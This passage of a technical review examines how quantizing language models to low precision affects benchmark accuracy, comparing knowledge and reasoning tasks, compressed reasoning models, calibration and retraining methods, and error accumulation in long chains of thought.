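UniComp's own multilingual test raises a further problem for the claim. Global-MMLU-Lite consists of MMLU-style questions in 14 languages. 4-bit GPTQ lowered Llama's average on it from 56.0% to 49.3%, but barely changed its score on the original MMLU. Von Rad and colleagues attribute the loss to a bias towards English. But Llama's score on the English part also fell, from 69.75% to 62.75%, or 28 questions out of 400. Language alone can't explain that drop, which they don't discuss. It may reflect differences between Global-MMLU-Lite and the original MMLU in the choice of questions or in how the team ran the tests.

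Multiple-choice scores can also mislead at very low precision, because a broken model that strongly favours one answer letter can still get a respectable MMLU score if that letter is right often enough. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) studied models whose weights take only three values and found that conversion to this format removed a substantial part of their stored knowledge, especially specialist facts.

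### A large loss in Bangla

*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) compares 8-bit and full-precision versions of three models on five tests in Bangla. All the tests are multiple choice or yes-no, and the models wrote no reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had a loss of up to 57.35% on "reasoning-heavy" tasks, while the other two models lost little. The table gives accuracy before and after quantization, in percent.

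| Test | Chance | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla MMLU | 25 | 36.9 → 23.3 | 35.8 → 33.3 | 44.0 → 44.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 44.0 → 18.8 | 43.3 → 43.2 | 45.1 → 45.6 |
| OpenbookQA | 25 | 58.4 → 26.8 | 56.7 → 56.7 | 54.5 → 54.3 |
| PIQA | 50 | 64.1 → 49.7 | 55.9 → 56.4 | 61.7 → 61.8 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 50 | 53.9 → 50.9 | 91.4 → 90.7 | 85.4 → 85.4 |

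The 57.35% is a relative loss on CommonsenseQA, from 44.0% to 18.8%. The quantized GPT-OSS scored about as well as random guessing on all five tests. Its BoolQ score fell by only three points, but it was already close to chance before quantization, so the small drop is weak evidence for Hossain and colleagues' conclusion that reading comprehension is more robust than reasoning. Llama's score fell slightly more on BoolQ than on CommonsenseQA or OpenbookQA.

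Quantization to 8 bits is an unlikely cause of such a collapse, since it barely changed recall in the Qwen2.5 models. The quantized GPT-OSS file has "ShiningValiant3" in its name, which suggests that someone had modified the model in other ways before compressing it. The file was in GGUF format, while the other two models used GPTQ. The researchers acknowledge that they had no GPTQ version of GPT-OSS for comparison and did not know what calibration text the GGUF file's makers had used.

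They had expected Bangla might amplify the damage, because its script breaks into longer and rarer token sequences than English. The 8-bit Llama and Qwen results give little support to this, though Llama lost 2.5 points on MMLU. UniComp's 4-bit results are similar. On the Bengali part of Global-MMLU-Lite, Llama's score fell from 45.50% to 44.75% with GPTQ, a difference of three questions.

### Seven small models

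*Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models* (Rahimov, 2026) reports results for seven chat models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits with bitsandbytes. The dataset labels ARC-Challenge as factual knowledge, GSM8K as mathematical reasoning and HellaSwag as commonsense. The table gives the relative loss on each benchmark in percent, with negative numbers for improvements.

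| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.7 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.6 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 18.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.3 | −1.7 | 1.7 |

The models lost an average of 8% on GSM8K and 3% on ARC-Challenge. Most of this apparent knowledge bias comes from the three models below 2 billion parameters, which lost 15% on GSM8K and 5% on ARC-Challenge. The four larger models lost about 2% on each.

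Raw accuracy on a four-option test also understates the loss, because guessing alone scores about 25%. Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped about five points from an ARC-Challenge score of 54.35%, which is 29 points above chance. It lost about 17% of its above-chance accuracy, more than its 10.6% loss on GSM8K. After the same correction, SmolLM2 still lost much more on GSM8K than on ARC-Challenge.

Rahimov also tested code generation, multilingual mathematics and instruction following. Code results ranged from a 6% improvement to a 57% loss. The ranking of tests by how much they degraded differed a great deal between models, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At that level, if one test degrades more than another in one model, it also does so in a second model about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

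This evidence deserves limited weight. Rahimov ran each test once, with one quantization method and one benchmark per ability. The standard error of an ARC-Challenge score is about 1.5 points, roughly the size of most of the losses on that benchmark. None of the tests measures closed-book recall.

### Model, method and kind of task

Varying the model and method as well as the task helps show how much the kind of task matters. Zhou and colleagues did this with 76 compressed versions of ten models. Their knowledge tasks are closed-book TriviaQA and MMLU, and their reasoning tasks are GSM8K, MathQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge. The table shows the share of chance-adjusted accuracy that four models of similar size retained at 3 bits, with knowledge first and reasoning second. SPQR is a method that uses higher precision to store the weights that are hardest to round.

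| Model | Nearest-value rounding | AWQ | GPTQ | SPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 / 54 | 68 / 61 | 75 / 76 | 85 / 87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34 / 24 | 71 / 64 | 58 / 60 | 86 / 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 / 32 | 83 / 80 | 83 / 73 | 91 / 88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 / 23 | 79 / 79 | 79 / 80 | 89 / 88 |

The choice of method makes the largest difference. Switching from nearest-value rounding to SPQR raised the share of accuracy retained by 33 to 64 points, depending on the model and the kind of task. Model family also matters. Under GPTQ, Llama-3-8B kept 58% of its knowledge accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B kept 83%. In this table, the shares of knowledge and reasoning accuracy retained by the same compressed model differ by at most about ten points.

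Knowledge held up better than reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and method that the study tested at 3 bits, and reasoning held up better in the other 11. On average, knowledge retained 3.5 points more than reasoning, or about two points more under GPTQ alone. This gap is much smaller than the one UniComp found in Llama. The knowledge figure averages TriviaQA with MMLU, so it could still hide a larger loss in closed-book recall.

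Model size matters about as much as quantization method. With 3-bit GPTQ, Qwen3-0.6B kept 16% of its knowledge accuracy and 21% of its reasoning accuracy, while Qwen3-4B kept 66% of each. Singh and colleagues found a similar dependence on size for recall alone. The standard 4-bit file of Granite-4.0-H-350M, the smallest model they tested, lost 12.5% of its word definitions, while models with at least a billion parameters lost no significant amount.

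Wang and Bagci found the same pattern when they corrected Li and colleagues' 2024 3-bit results for chance. Scores fell 42% on GSM8K and 38% on MMLU in a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 14% and 10% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The gap between the tests was widest in the 13-billion-parameter model, where scores fell 34% and 17%. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of tasks, including this one. In nine, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared tests within one answer format.

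Model family and size don't predict accuracy loss in any simple way. In UniComp, Llama-3.1-8B lost far more accuracy on MATH-500 than Qwen2.5-7B. Among the 3-billion-parameter models in von Rad and colleagues' appendix, Qwen lost more. With AWQ, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 67.4% to 47.8%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 22.8% to 20.8%.

Results for the same model also differ between studies. In UniComp, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.2 points on GSM8K with GPTQ and 3.5 with AWQ. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) used the 4-bit format from bitsandbytes and found a loss of only 1.2 points, from a higher starting score of 82.6%. In that study the model also lost 1.6 points on each of ARC and StrategyQA, and 1.8 on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. The loss on multi-step arithmetic was the smallest of the four, but the differences are within the margin of error.

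Wang and Bagci tested whether different models lose abilities in the same order. For short answers, the order was similar across models under the two pruning methods, with median correlations of 0.92 and 0.93. Under GPTQ the median was only 0.095, although this rests on six pairs of models. Each model's losses under GPTQ resembled its own losses under random damage, so the order seems to depend on the model. A ranking measured on one quantized model is therefore a poor guide to another. Their predictions also worked less well for long answers, including GSM8K with written reasoning, which they tested only with pruning and random noise.

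## Benchmark scores of compressed reasoning models

Most models in the benchmark suites were ordinary chat models, which write a short solution or none, whereas reasoning models work through a problem at much greater length. Most later studies of compressed reasoning models copy or extend one by Liu and colleagues.

### The reference study

The seven compressed models have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek distilled six of them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from its large reasoning model, R1. The seventh, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and earns a reward for good answers.

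Each model was tested on five benchmarks: AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. Answers were sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so scores vary a little from run to run. Each answer was limited to 32,768 tokens.

With weights compressed to 4 bits using AWQ, the distilled Qwen models lost 0.8 to 1.9 points on average across the five tests, and the two Llama models lost 2.6 and 3.4 points. With weights, activations and cache all compressed to 8 bits, the models lost nothing on average when the best of three methods was chosen for each model. This slightly understates the loss, because the choice depends on the test scores themselves. SmoothQuant, one of the three methods, lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 4.4 points.

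Quantizing weights to 3 bits lowered scores far more. The average loss with AWQ was 16.6 points for the smallest Qwen model and 3.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy in percent.

| Test | Full precision | 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 3-bit weights (AWQ) | Points lost at 3 bits | Share retained at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 45.0 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 67% |
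| LiveCodeBench | 35.5 | 35.8 | 25.4 | 10.1 | 72% |
| MATH-500 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 4.8 | 95% |
| GSM8K | 91.4 | 90.7 | 89.0 | 2.4 | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 1.5 | 97% |

The 3-bit version of the model lost a third of its AIME score but almost none of its GSM8K score. Someone who tested it only on school-level word problems like those in GSM8K would conclude that quantization had done little harm.

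Other groups have reproduced the drop. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found that 3-bit AWQ lowered the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0%. The reference study found a similar drop, from 84.4% to 48.8%. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the experiment on Huawei's Ascend chips, where the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy fell from 48.3% to 34.2%.

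The finding that 4-bit quantization barely lowers scores holds less reliably for small models. Luo and colleagues measured average losses of 3.7 and 4.4 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, depending on the method. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested small models trained to reason for a set number of tokens in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ significantly lowered scores on AIME, GPQA and law-school admission questions at every length from 512 to 3,600 tokens, and the team continued with only 8-bit models.

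Compressing a larger model is still often a better use of memory than running a smaller one at full precision. A 3-bit version of either 32-billion-parameter model takes about 14.5 GB, roughly the same as the 7-billion-parameter model at full precision, and scores about 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

### Do harder problems lose more?

Liu and colleagues conclude that quantization lowers scores up to four times as much on harder tasks as on simpler ones. Their example is the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lost 4.17 points on AIME, 1.40 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K with weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits. These losses don't give a factor of four, since the AIME loss is three times the MATH-500 loss and the GSM8K loss is zero. The 7-billion-parameter model above lost six times as many points on AIME as on GSM8K. The factor of four is best read as a rough indication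 that the gap is large.

Most of the models lost more accuracy on harder benchmarks, but the paper's appendix includes a clear exception. With 3-bit GPTQ, the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost 19 points on AIME, 33 on MATH-500 and 40 on GSM8K, the easiest of the three. This is partly because the model solved only 34% of the AIME problems before quantization, so it had fewer points to lose. The relative loss was still larger on AIME, where the model kept 44% of its original score, compared with 54% on GSM8K.

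The comparison also changes if one looks at the relative increase in wrong answers. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 3 bits, wrong answers nearly doubled on MATH-500, from 27 to 51 out of 500, but rose by about a quarter on AIME, from 66 to 84 out of 120. The model initially made few errors on MATH-500, so losing about five percentage points there nearly doubled its error rate.

MATH-500 groups its problems into five difficulty levels, which allows a cleaner comparison within a single test. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with everything at 4 bits roughly matched the original overall but lost over 2 points at level 5. This agrees with the claim, although 2 points at that level is only about three problems.

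### Weights, activations or the cache

The study compressed different parts of the same models, so its results can help show which part matters most when the output is long. AIME is the best test for this because the models often write more than 10,000 tokens per problem. The table gives AIME accuracy in percent. The weight columns use AWQ, and the "everything" column uses FlatQuant, which learns a transformation for each layer to even out its outliers. The cache columns use QuaRot, which spreads outliers by rotating the numbers, except for the 7-billion-parameter model. QuaRot caused that model's collapse described earlier, so its cache scores use a simplified version of KVQuant.

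| Model | Full precision | Cache, 4 bits | Weights, 4 bits | Everything, 4 bits | Cache, 3 bits | Weights, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 45.0 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 55.8 | 55.8 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 47.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 61.7 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 51.7 |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 34.2 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 15.0 |
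| Distilled Llama, 70B | 59.2 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 55.0 | 42.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 73.3 | 76.7 | 69.2 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 58.3 |

Compressing the cache to 4 bits lowers scores by an average of only 0.3 points across the six models. The loss is 3.6 points with 4-bit weights and 9.0 with everything compressed to 4 bits. At 3 bits, compressing the weights lowers scores more than compressing the cache in every model, with average losses of 14.0 and 5.4 points.

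The cache result is a little surprising because the model rereads the cache at every step, so one might expect errors there to do the most damage in a long chain of reasoning. They do in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, whose key and value layers add large constants, called biases, that create extreme outliers in the cache. The simplified KVQuant works on these models because it rounds the keys before the layer adds the bias.

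No column in the table compresses activations alone, so their separate effect can't be isolated. The "everything" column also rounds weights more coarsely than the weight-only columns do, with one scale per channel instead of one per 128 weights. *RECAP* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, keeping weights and cache at 4 bits and changing only the activations, from 8 bits to 4. The table below shows AIME accuracy for FlatQuant and for RECAP, the paper's own method, which builds on FlatQuant.

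| Model | Full precision | FlatQuant, 8-bit activations | FlatQuant, 4-bit activations | RECAP, 8-bit activations | RECAP, 4-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 22.1 | 18.3 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 46.1 | 35.8 | 26.1 | 43.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.9 | 57.5 | 32.8 | 58.3 | 48.6 |

Low activation precision causes nearly all of the loss in Qwen3-4B, where FlatQuant loses 1.4 points with 8-bit activations and 26.1 with 4-bit ones. It causes about half of the loss in the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. The smallest model does badly with FlatQuant at both activation precisions, so its loss must have another cause, probably the outliers in its cache.

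Quantizing activations to 4 bits usually harms long outputs the most, but quantizing the key-value cache does more harm in models with extreme outliers in the cache. Among formats that quantize only the weights, large losses begin at 3 bits.

### Distilled models and reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also report that models trained by reinforcement learning lose more accuracy when quantized than distilled ones do. With 3-bit AWQ weights, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME, while the distilled Qwen model of the same size lost 10. With a 3-bit cache, the reported losses were about 17 and 8 points. The researchers suggest that a distilled model learns general reasoning habits from a stronger model and that these habits survive compression, whereas reinforcement learning produces specialized behaviour that small errors disrupt.

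The evidence for this is thin. The figures for the cache come from the simplified KVQuant, although the paper recommends QuaRot for models of this size. With QuaRot, the losses are 6.7 and 2.5 points, which is the same pattern but less pronounced. For weights, changing the method reverses the result. With 3-bit GPTQ, QwQ lost 0.8 points on AIME and the distilled model lost 4.2. With FlatQuant and everything at 4 bits, QwQ lost 1.7 and the distilled model again lost 4.2.

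In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used quantization-aware training to produce 3-bit versions of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and of Qwen3-4B, which they class as trained by reinforcement learning. When they trained on ordinary worked solutions, Qwen3-4B lost an average of 21.4 points across the three mathematics tests, and the distilled model lost 10.5. When they trained each compressed model to match its original's word probabilities, the losses were 9.3 and 8.1. The training method affected the losses more than the model's origin did.

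In Ruan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B kept 96% of its average score when quantized with FlatQuant to 4-bit weights and cache and 8-bit activations, while the distilled 7-billion-parameter model kept 89%. These comparisons also mix model families and sizes, so none of them can isolate the effect of the training method. That would require training one base model both ways and compressing both versions identically.

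### The same method on different chips

Luo and colleagues tested whether the published results hold on Ascend hardware. The results mostly hold for 8-bit formats and 4-bit weights, at least for models with 7 billion or more parameters, but not for FlatQuant with everything at 4 bits. The table compares average accuracy over the same five tests, with GPU figures from Liu and colleagues.

| Model | Full precision, GPU | Everything at 4 bits, GPU | Full precision, Ascend | Everything at 4 bits, Ascend |
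|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 48.7 | 38.4 | 50.9 | 11.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 63.3 | 52.9 | 62.9 | 37.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 71.9 | 67.4 | 71.1 | 32.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.0 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 64.8 |

The 14-billion-parameter model lost 4.5 points on one platform and 39 on the other, although both used the same algorithm and nominal precision. On Ascend, it solved 4% of AIME problems, down from 57.5%, and often failed to stop generating text.

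Low-precision arithmetic can't have caused the difference, because both teams simulated it by rounding the numbers but calculating with them at higher precision. The difference arose during calibration, when FlatQuant adjusts each layer to reproduce the original layer's outputs. On Ascend, the error in a few layers fluctuated instead of shrinking, and one bad layer was enough to ruin the model. The same code calibrated smoothly on a second type of processor.

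Tuning individual layers raised the average accuracy of quantized Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice and other short-answer tests from 29% to 67%, compared with 73% at full precision. Similar efforts failed on the distilled reasoning models. Because the two groups of tests used different models, this difference may not mean that long reasoning is more fragile.

The Ascend study reports an average score of 81.29 for the full-precision QwQ-32B, but the model's five scores average 77.76, so the reported losses for that model are 3.5 points too high. Measured from the correct average, QwQ's score does not drop with 4-bit AWQ weights, and it drops by 4.2 points instead of 7.7 with 3-bit AWQ weights.

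QwQ also lost the fewest points under 4-bit FlatQuant on Ascend, 13 compared with 26 to 39 for the distilled models. This result also doesn't fit the idea that reinforcement learning makes models fragile, although QwQ was the largest model in the study.

### What newer methods have recovered

By late 2026, methods designed for reasoning models had removed much of the damage that the reference study measured. Some change only the compression itself, and others train the compressed model further.

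RECAP changes the calibration text. FlatQuant normally calibrates each layer on passages of a few thousand tokens, but a reasoning model attends to a much longer history of quantized keys and values as it generates. Ruan and colleagues showed the effect on a text of about 8,000 tokens. A model calibrated on windows half that long diverged from the original model by 0.14 nats per token over the first thousand tokens and by 7.33 over the last thousand.

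RECAP trains each layer on a block of about 4,000 tokens while the layer reads up to 12,000 earlier tokens from a compressed cache. The block moves along the text until it has covered every position. A second component penalizes errors in the cache according to how much they would distort what later tokens read.

With everything quantized to 4 bits, RECAP scored 9.7, 8.6 and 15.8 points higher than FlatQuant on AIME in the three models tabulated earlier. Its gains on GSM8K were at most 3.1 points, partly because quantization had lowered those scores less. In an ablation on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the longer history alone raised the AIME score from 8.6% to 15.0%, and the penalty added another 3.3 points. Calibrating on short text therefore caused some of the fragility of long reasoning seen in earlier studies.

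CodeQuant2 compresses weights and activations. It rotates and rescales the activations to reduce outliers, then replaces each weight with one of a few learned values instead of evenly spaced ones. It uses 32 values for sensitive parts of the network and 8 for tolerant parts, for an average of 4 bits. In *CodeQuant2*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, which have 30 problems each. The table shows the accuracy of CodeQuant2 and QuaRot, in percent, with 4-bit weights.

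| Model | Exam | Full precision | QuaRot, 4-bit activations | CodeQuant2, 4-bit activations | QuaRot, 8-bit activations | CodeQuant2, 8-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2025 | 68.8 | 0.4 | 56.3 | 17.5 | 60.0 |
| | 2026 | 70.8 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 8.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 62.5 | 3.3 | 47.9 | 20.0 | 61.3 |
| | 2026 | 64.6 | 0.4 | 50.4 | 13.3 | 64.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 2025 | 28.3 | 19.2 | 24.6 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
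| | 2026 | 25.0 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |

With 8-bit activations, CodeQuant2 comes within about two points of full precision in five of the six rows. With 4-bit activations, the two Qwen3 models still lose 10 to 15 points. This agrees with the RECAP results on the source of the remaining damage. The models can't have memorized the answers to the 2026 exam, which took place after their release, and their losses on it are about the same size as on the 2025 exam.

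Liu, Yin and colleagues also gave each model eight attempts per problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. By that measure, Qwen3-4B-Thinking with 4-bit activations solved 80% of both the 2025 and 2026 exams, while the original solved 73% and 87%. The compressed model can apparently still solve most of the same problems, but it succeeds on fewer attempts.

RECAP did better when calibrated on a longer history, but CodeQuant2 did best when calibrated on the first 256 tokens of each solution, where activations fluctuate most. Extending this to 768 tokens lowered CodeQuant2's 2025 score from 56.3% to 46.7%. The methods may differ because of the cache, which RECAP compresses to 4 bits and which grows with every token.

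Further training recovers more of the lost accuracy but takes more compute. In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with weights, activations and cache all in Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format. It scored 65.9% on AIME, compared with 56.8% for the original model. Most of that gain came from the extra training, since the original reached 65.5% after the same amount of training at full precision. Measured against that score, 4-bit compression did not lower the model's AIME score.

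3-bit weights are harder to repair. In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) let the compressed model write its own solutions and trained it to match the original model's word probabilities at each step. The table shows the percent accuracy of their method, OnQ, and of plain GPTQ, both at 3 bits. MMLU-Redux is a revised version of MMLU.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, full precision | GPTQ | OnQ | Qwen3-8B, full precision | GPTQ | OnQ |
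|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| MATH-500 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 70.4 | 51.9 | 62.6 | 71.9 | 57.4 | 67.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 71.7 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 63.4 | 69.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | 84.0 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 54.0 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 59.9 | 50.3 | 55.4 |

Training reduced the drop in AIME score from 18.5 points to 7.8 in the smaller model and from 14.4 to 4.8 in the larger one. The drops on GSM8K and MATH-500 were already close to zero. At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B scored 1.3% on GSM8K with GPTQ and 93.5% with OnQ, but it scored only 44.1% on AIME with OnQ.

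### What these scores leave out

None of these studies includes a closed-book test of recall, so they can't show by themselves whether reasoning degrades more than recall. The closest substitutes are GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux, but both are multiple-choice, and the model can reason at length before answering.

With 3-bit AWQ, the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept far more of its GPQA score than of its AIME score, but the 14-billion-parameter version lost more on GPQA. The larger model's GPQA accuracy fell from 63.6% to 54.0%, leaving 75% of its original score after adjusting for chance, while it kept 85% of its AIME score.

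In Zheng and colleagues' results, quantization lowered scores on knowledge-heavy tests more than on easy mathematics tests but less than on hard ones. Quantizing Qwen3-8B to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered its score by 0.8 points on GSM8K, 3.4 on MMLU-Redux, 9.6 on GPQA and 14.4 on AIME. Knowledge therefore appears more fragile than reasoning if reasoning is measured by GSM8K, but less fragile if it is measured by AIME.

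Lv and colleagues made the most direct comparison between reasoning tests and other tests. With 3-bit GPTQ, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 11.7 points on AIME and 12.8 on MATH-500, but only 1.0 on WinoGrande and 3.1 on HellaSwag. Adjusting for chance raises the last two losses only to about 2 and 4 points, so guessing doesn't explain the gap. Like UniComp's knowledge score, WinoGrande and HellaSwag hardly test facts, so the small losses on them are weak evidence of how much factual recall the 3-bit model kept.

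## Where errors enter long chains of reasoning, and what repairs them

Compressed reasoning models lose far more accuracy on AIME than on school word problems. AIME problems are harder, but their solutions are also much longer. In tests by Lotfi and colleagues, the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at full precision wrote about 12,700 tokens per AIME problem and 1,900 per GSM8K word problem. Longer solutions have more steps that can go wrong, so length alone might explain part of the gap.

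### How small errors add up

In the earlier example, compression lowers each step's success rate from 99% to 98%, and one failed step ruins the answer. Over 5 steps, the chance of a right answer falls from about 95% to 90%, but over 50 steps it falls from about 60% to 36%. The same damage to each step lowers accuracy by 5 points on the short problem and 24 on the long one, even though the long problem's steps are no harder.

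That assumes the model never corrects a mistake. If it catches nine mistakes in ten, the 50-step solution succeeds about 95% of the time at the higher per-step success rate and 90% at the lower one, so the gap shrinks to 5 points. But compression may also make the model worse at catching mistakes. If the compressed model catches only half of them, its 50-step success rate falls to about 60%. Worse checking can therefore reduce the success rate more than less accurate steps.

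As a rough test, Lee and colleagues sorted a model's AIME answers by length. The model was the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen, with weights, activations and cache in Nvidia's 4-bit format and no further training.

| Answer length (tokens) | Full precision (%) | 4 bits (%) | Points lost | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 8,000 | 92.1 | 84.6 | 7.5 | 92% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 6.6 | 88% |
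| 16,000 to 24,000 | 21.9 | 14.7 | 7.2 | 67% |
| 24,000 to 32,000 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 49% |

The share retained falls steadily as answers get longer, as expected if errors accumulate, but the loss stays at about seven points. Each row also contains different problems for the two versions, because each answer is sorted by its own length and a model writes most on the problems it finds hardest.

Zheng and colleagues used a cleaner grouping, by the length of the original model's answer to each question. They looked at 2-bit versions of Qwen3-1.7B produced by earlier training methods. On MATH-500 questions where the original model wrote a long answer, these versions recovered little of the lost accuracy and often hit the token limit, although the original model finished within it. Even with this grouping, the questions with long answers are probably also harder.

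### The first mistake

Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, looked for the step at which solutions go wrong. They compressed seven Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using AWQ and GPTQ for 4-bit weights and SmoothQuant for 8-bit weights and activations. Before comparing the original and compressed models, they briefly trained both on step-by-step solutions so that all wrote in the same format.

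DeepSeek-R1 then read each wrong answer, marked the first faulty step and classified the error. The label stood if at least three of four other language models agreed, and otherwise two people decided. The automatic labels matched the final human judgment in 97.2% of 9,908 cases. There were four broad types:

- conceptual errors, such as misunderstanding the problem or overlooking a constraint
- method errors, such as choosing the wrong procedure or misapplying a formula
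- execution errors, such as a slip in arithmetic or algebra
- reasoning errors, where a step doesn't follow from the one before

Li and colleagues found that compression mainly increased method and execution errors, and that the first error tended to come early and persist to the final answer. Compression therefore seems to leave problem comprehension about the same but make the models less reliable at carrying out solutions.

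However, the types don't separate recall from reasoning, because a model that misapplies a formula may have failed to recall it. The early position of the errors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because first errors tend to come early even when every step is equally likely to fail. With a 5% chance of error at each of ten steps, 56% of first errors fall in the first five.

The damage depended heavily on model size. With 4-bit GPTQ, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 72.5% to 69.6% on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, while the 0.5-billion-parameter model dropped from 24.0% to 7.2%. The AIME results involve too few solved problems to use. Llama-3.1-8B's 89% relative loss with AWQ means it solved one problem instead of nine.

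Li and colleagues then trained the 4-bit models on as few as 332 examples chosen to target these errors, which took three to five minutes on one GPU. Accuracy on mathematics returned to near its original level. This is too little training to teach a model much mathematics, so most of the skill had probably survived compression.

### Right answers that the model abandons

In longer chains of thought, a model can also reach the right answer and then fail to give it, which Lotfi and colleagues call an overthinking error. They classified the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers on MATH-500, labelling some by hand and the rest with GPT-5, whose labels agreed with theirs more than 95% of the time.

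| Version | Wrong answers out of 500 | Overthinking | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72 | 19 | 53 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 142 | 39 | 103 |
| Everything at 4 bits, FlatQuant | 168 | 64 | 104 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 265 | 139 | 126 |

Overthinking makes up 120 of the 193 extra errors under AWQ, but only 20 of 70 under GPTQ. Compressed models had already found the right answer in up to 52% of their failures, with the maximum under AWQ. Ordinary errors, such as wrong plans and arithmetic slips, roughly doubled or more in all three versions.

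To find the cause, the team ran the original and the 3-bit AWQ model on the same text and compared their next-token probabilities. The two differed most at words that open a new line of thought, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. The difference also tended to be larger where the original model's prediction was more uncertain (a rank correlation of 0.92). Rounding noise is more likely to change which token is chosen when the probabilities are close, and a single "wait" can lead to another thousand tokens of checking.

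The team tested this by lowering the scores of 50 such words by a fixed amount at every step. In the 3-bit AWQ model, overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58 and wrong answers from 265 to 194. Penalizing 50 random words had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which words were penalized.

The penalty also helped the full-precision models, though, so the table compares the average number of points lost to 3-bit AWQ with and without the penalty. The averages cover five tests and are calculated from the team's scores.

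| Model | Loss without the penalty | Loss with the penalty on both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 19.5 | 15.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.1 | 7.0 |

The penalty narrows the gap between the original and the compressed copy only for the smallest model. For most of the others, it helps the original more. These scores use the best penalty strength for each version, which inflates both, but nothing suggests it inflates one much more than the other. The penalty seems to reduce a tendency that all these reasoning models share, and in larger models it does little to undo the effect of compression. Lotfi and colleagues likewise describe quantization as amplifying an existing tendency.

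### Uncertain words or confident digits

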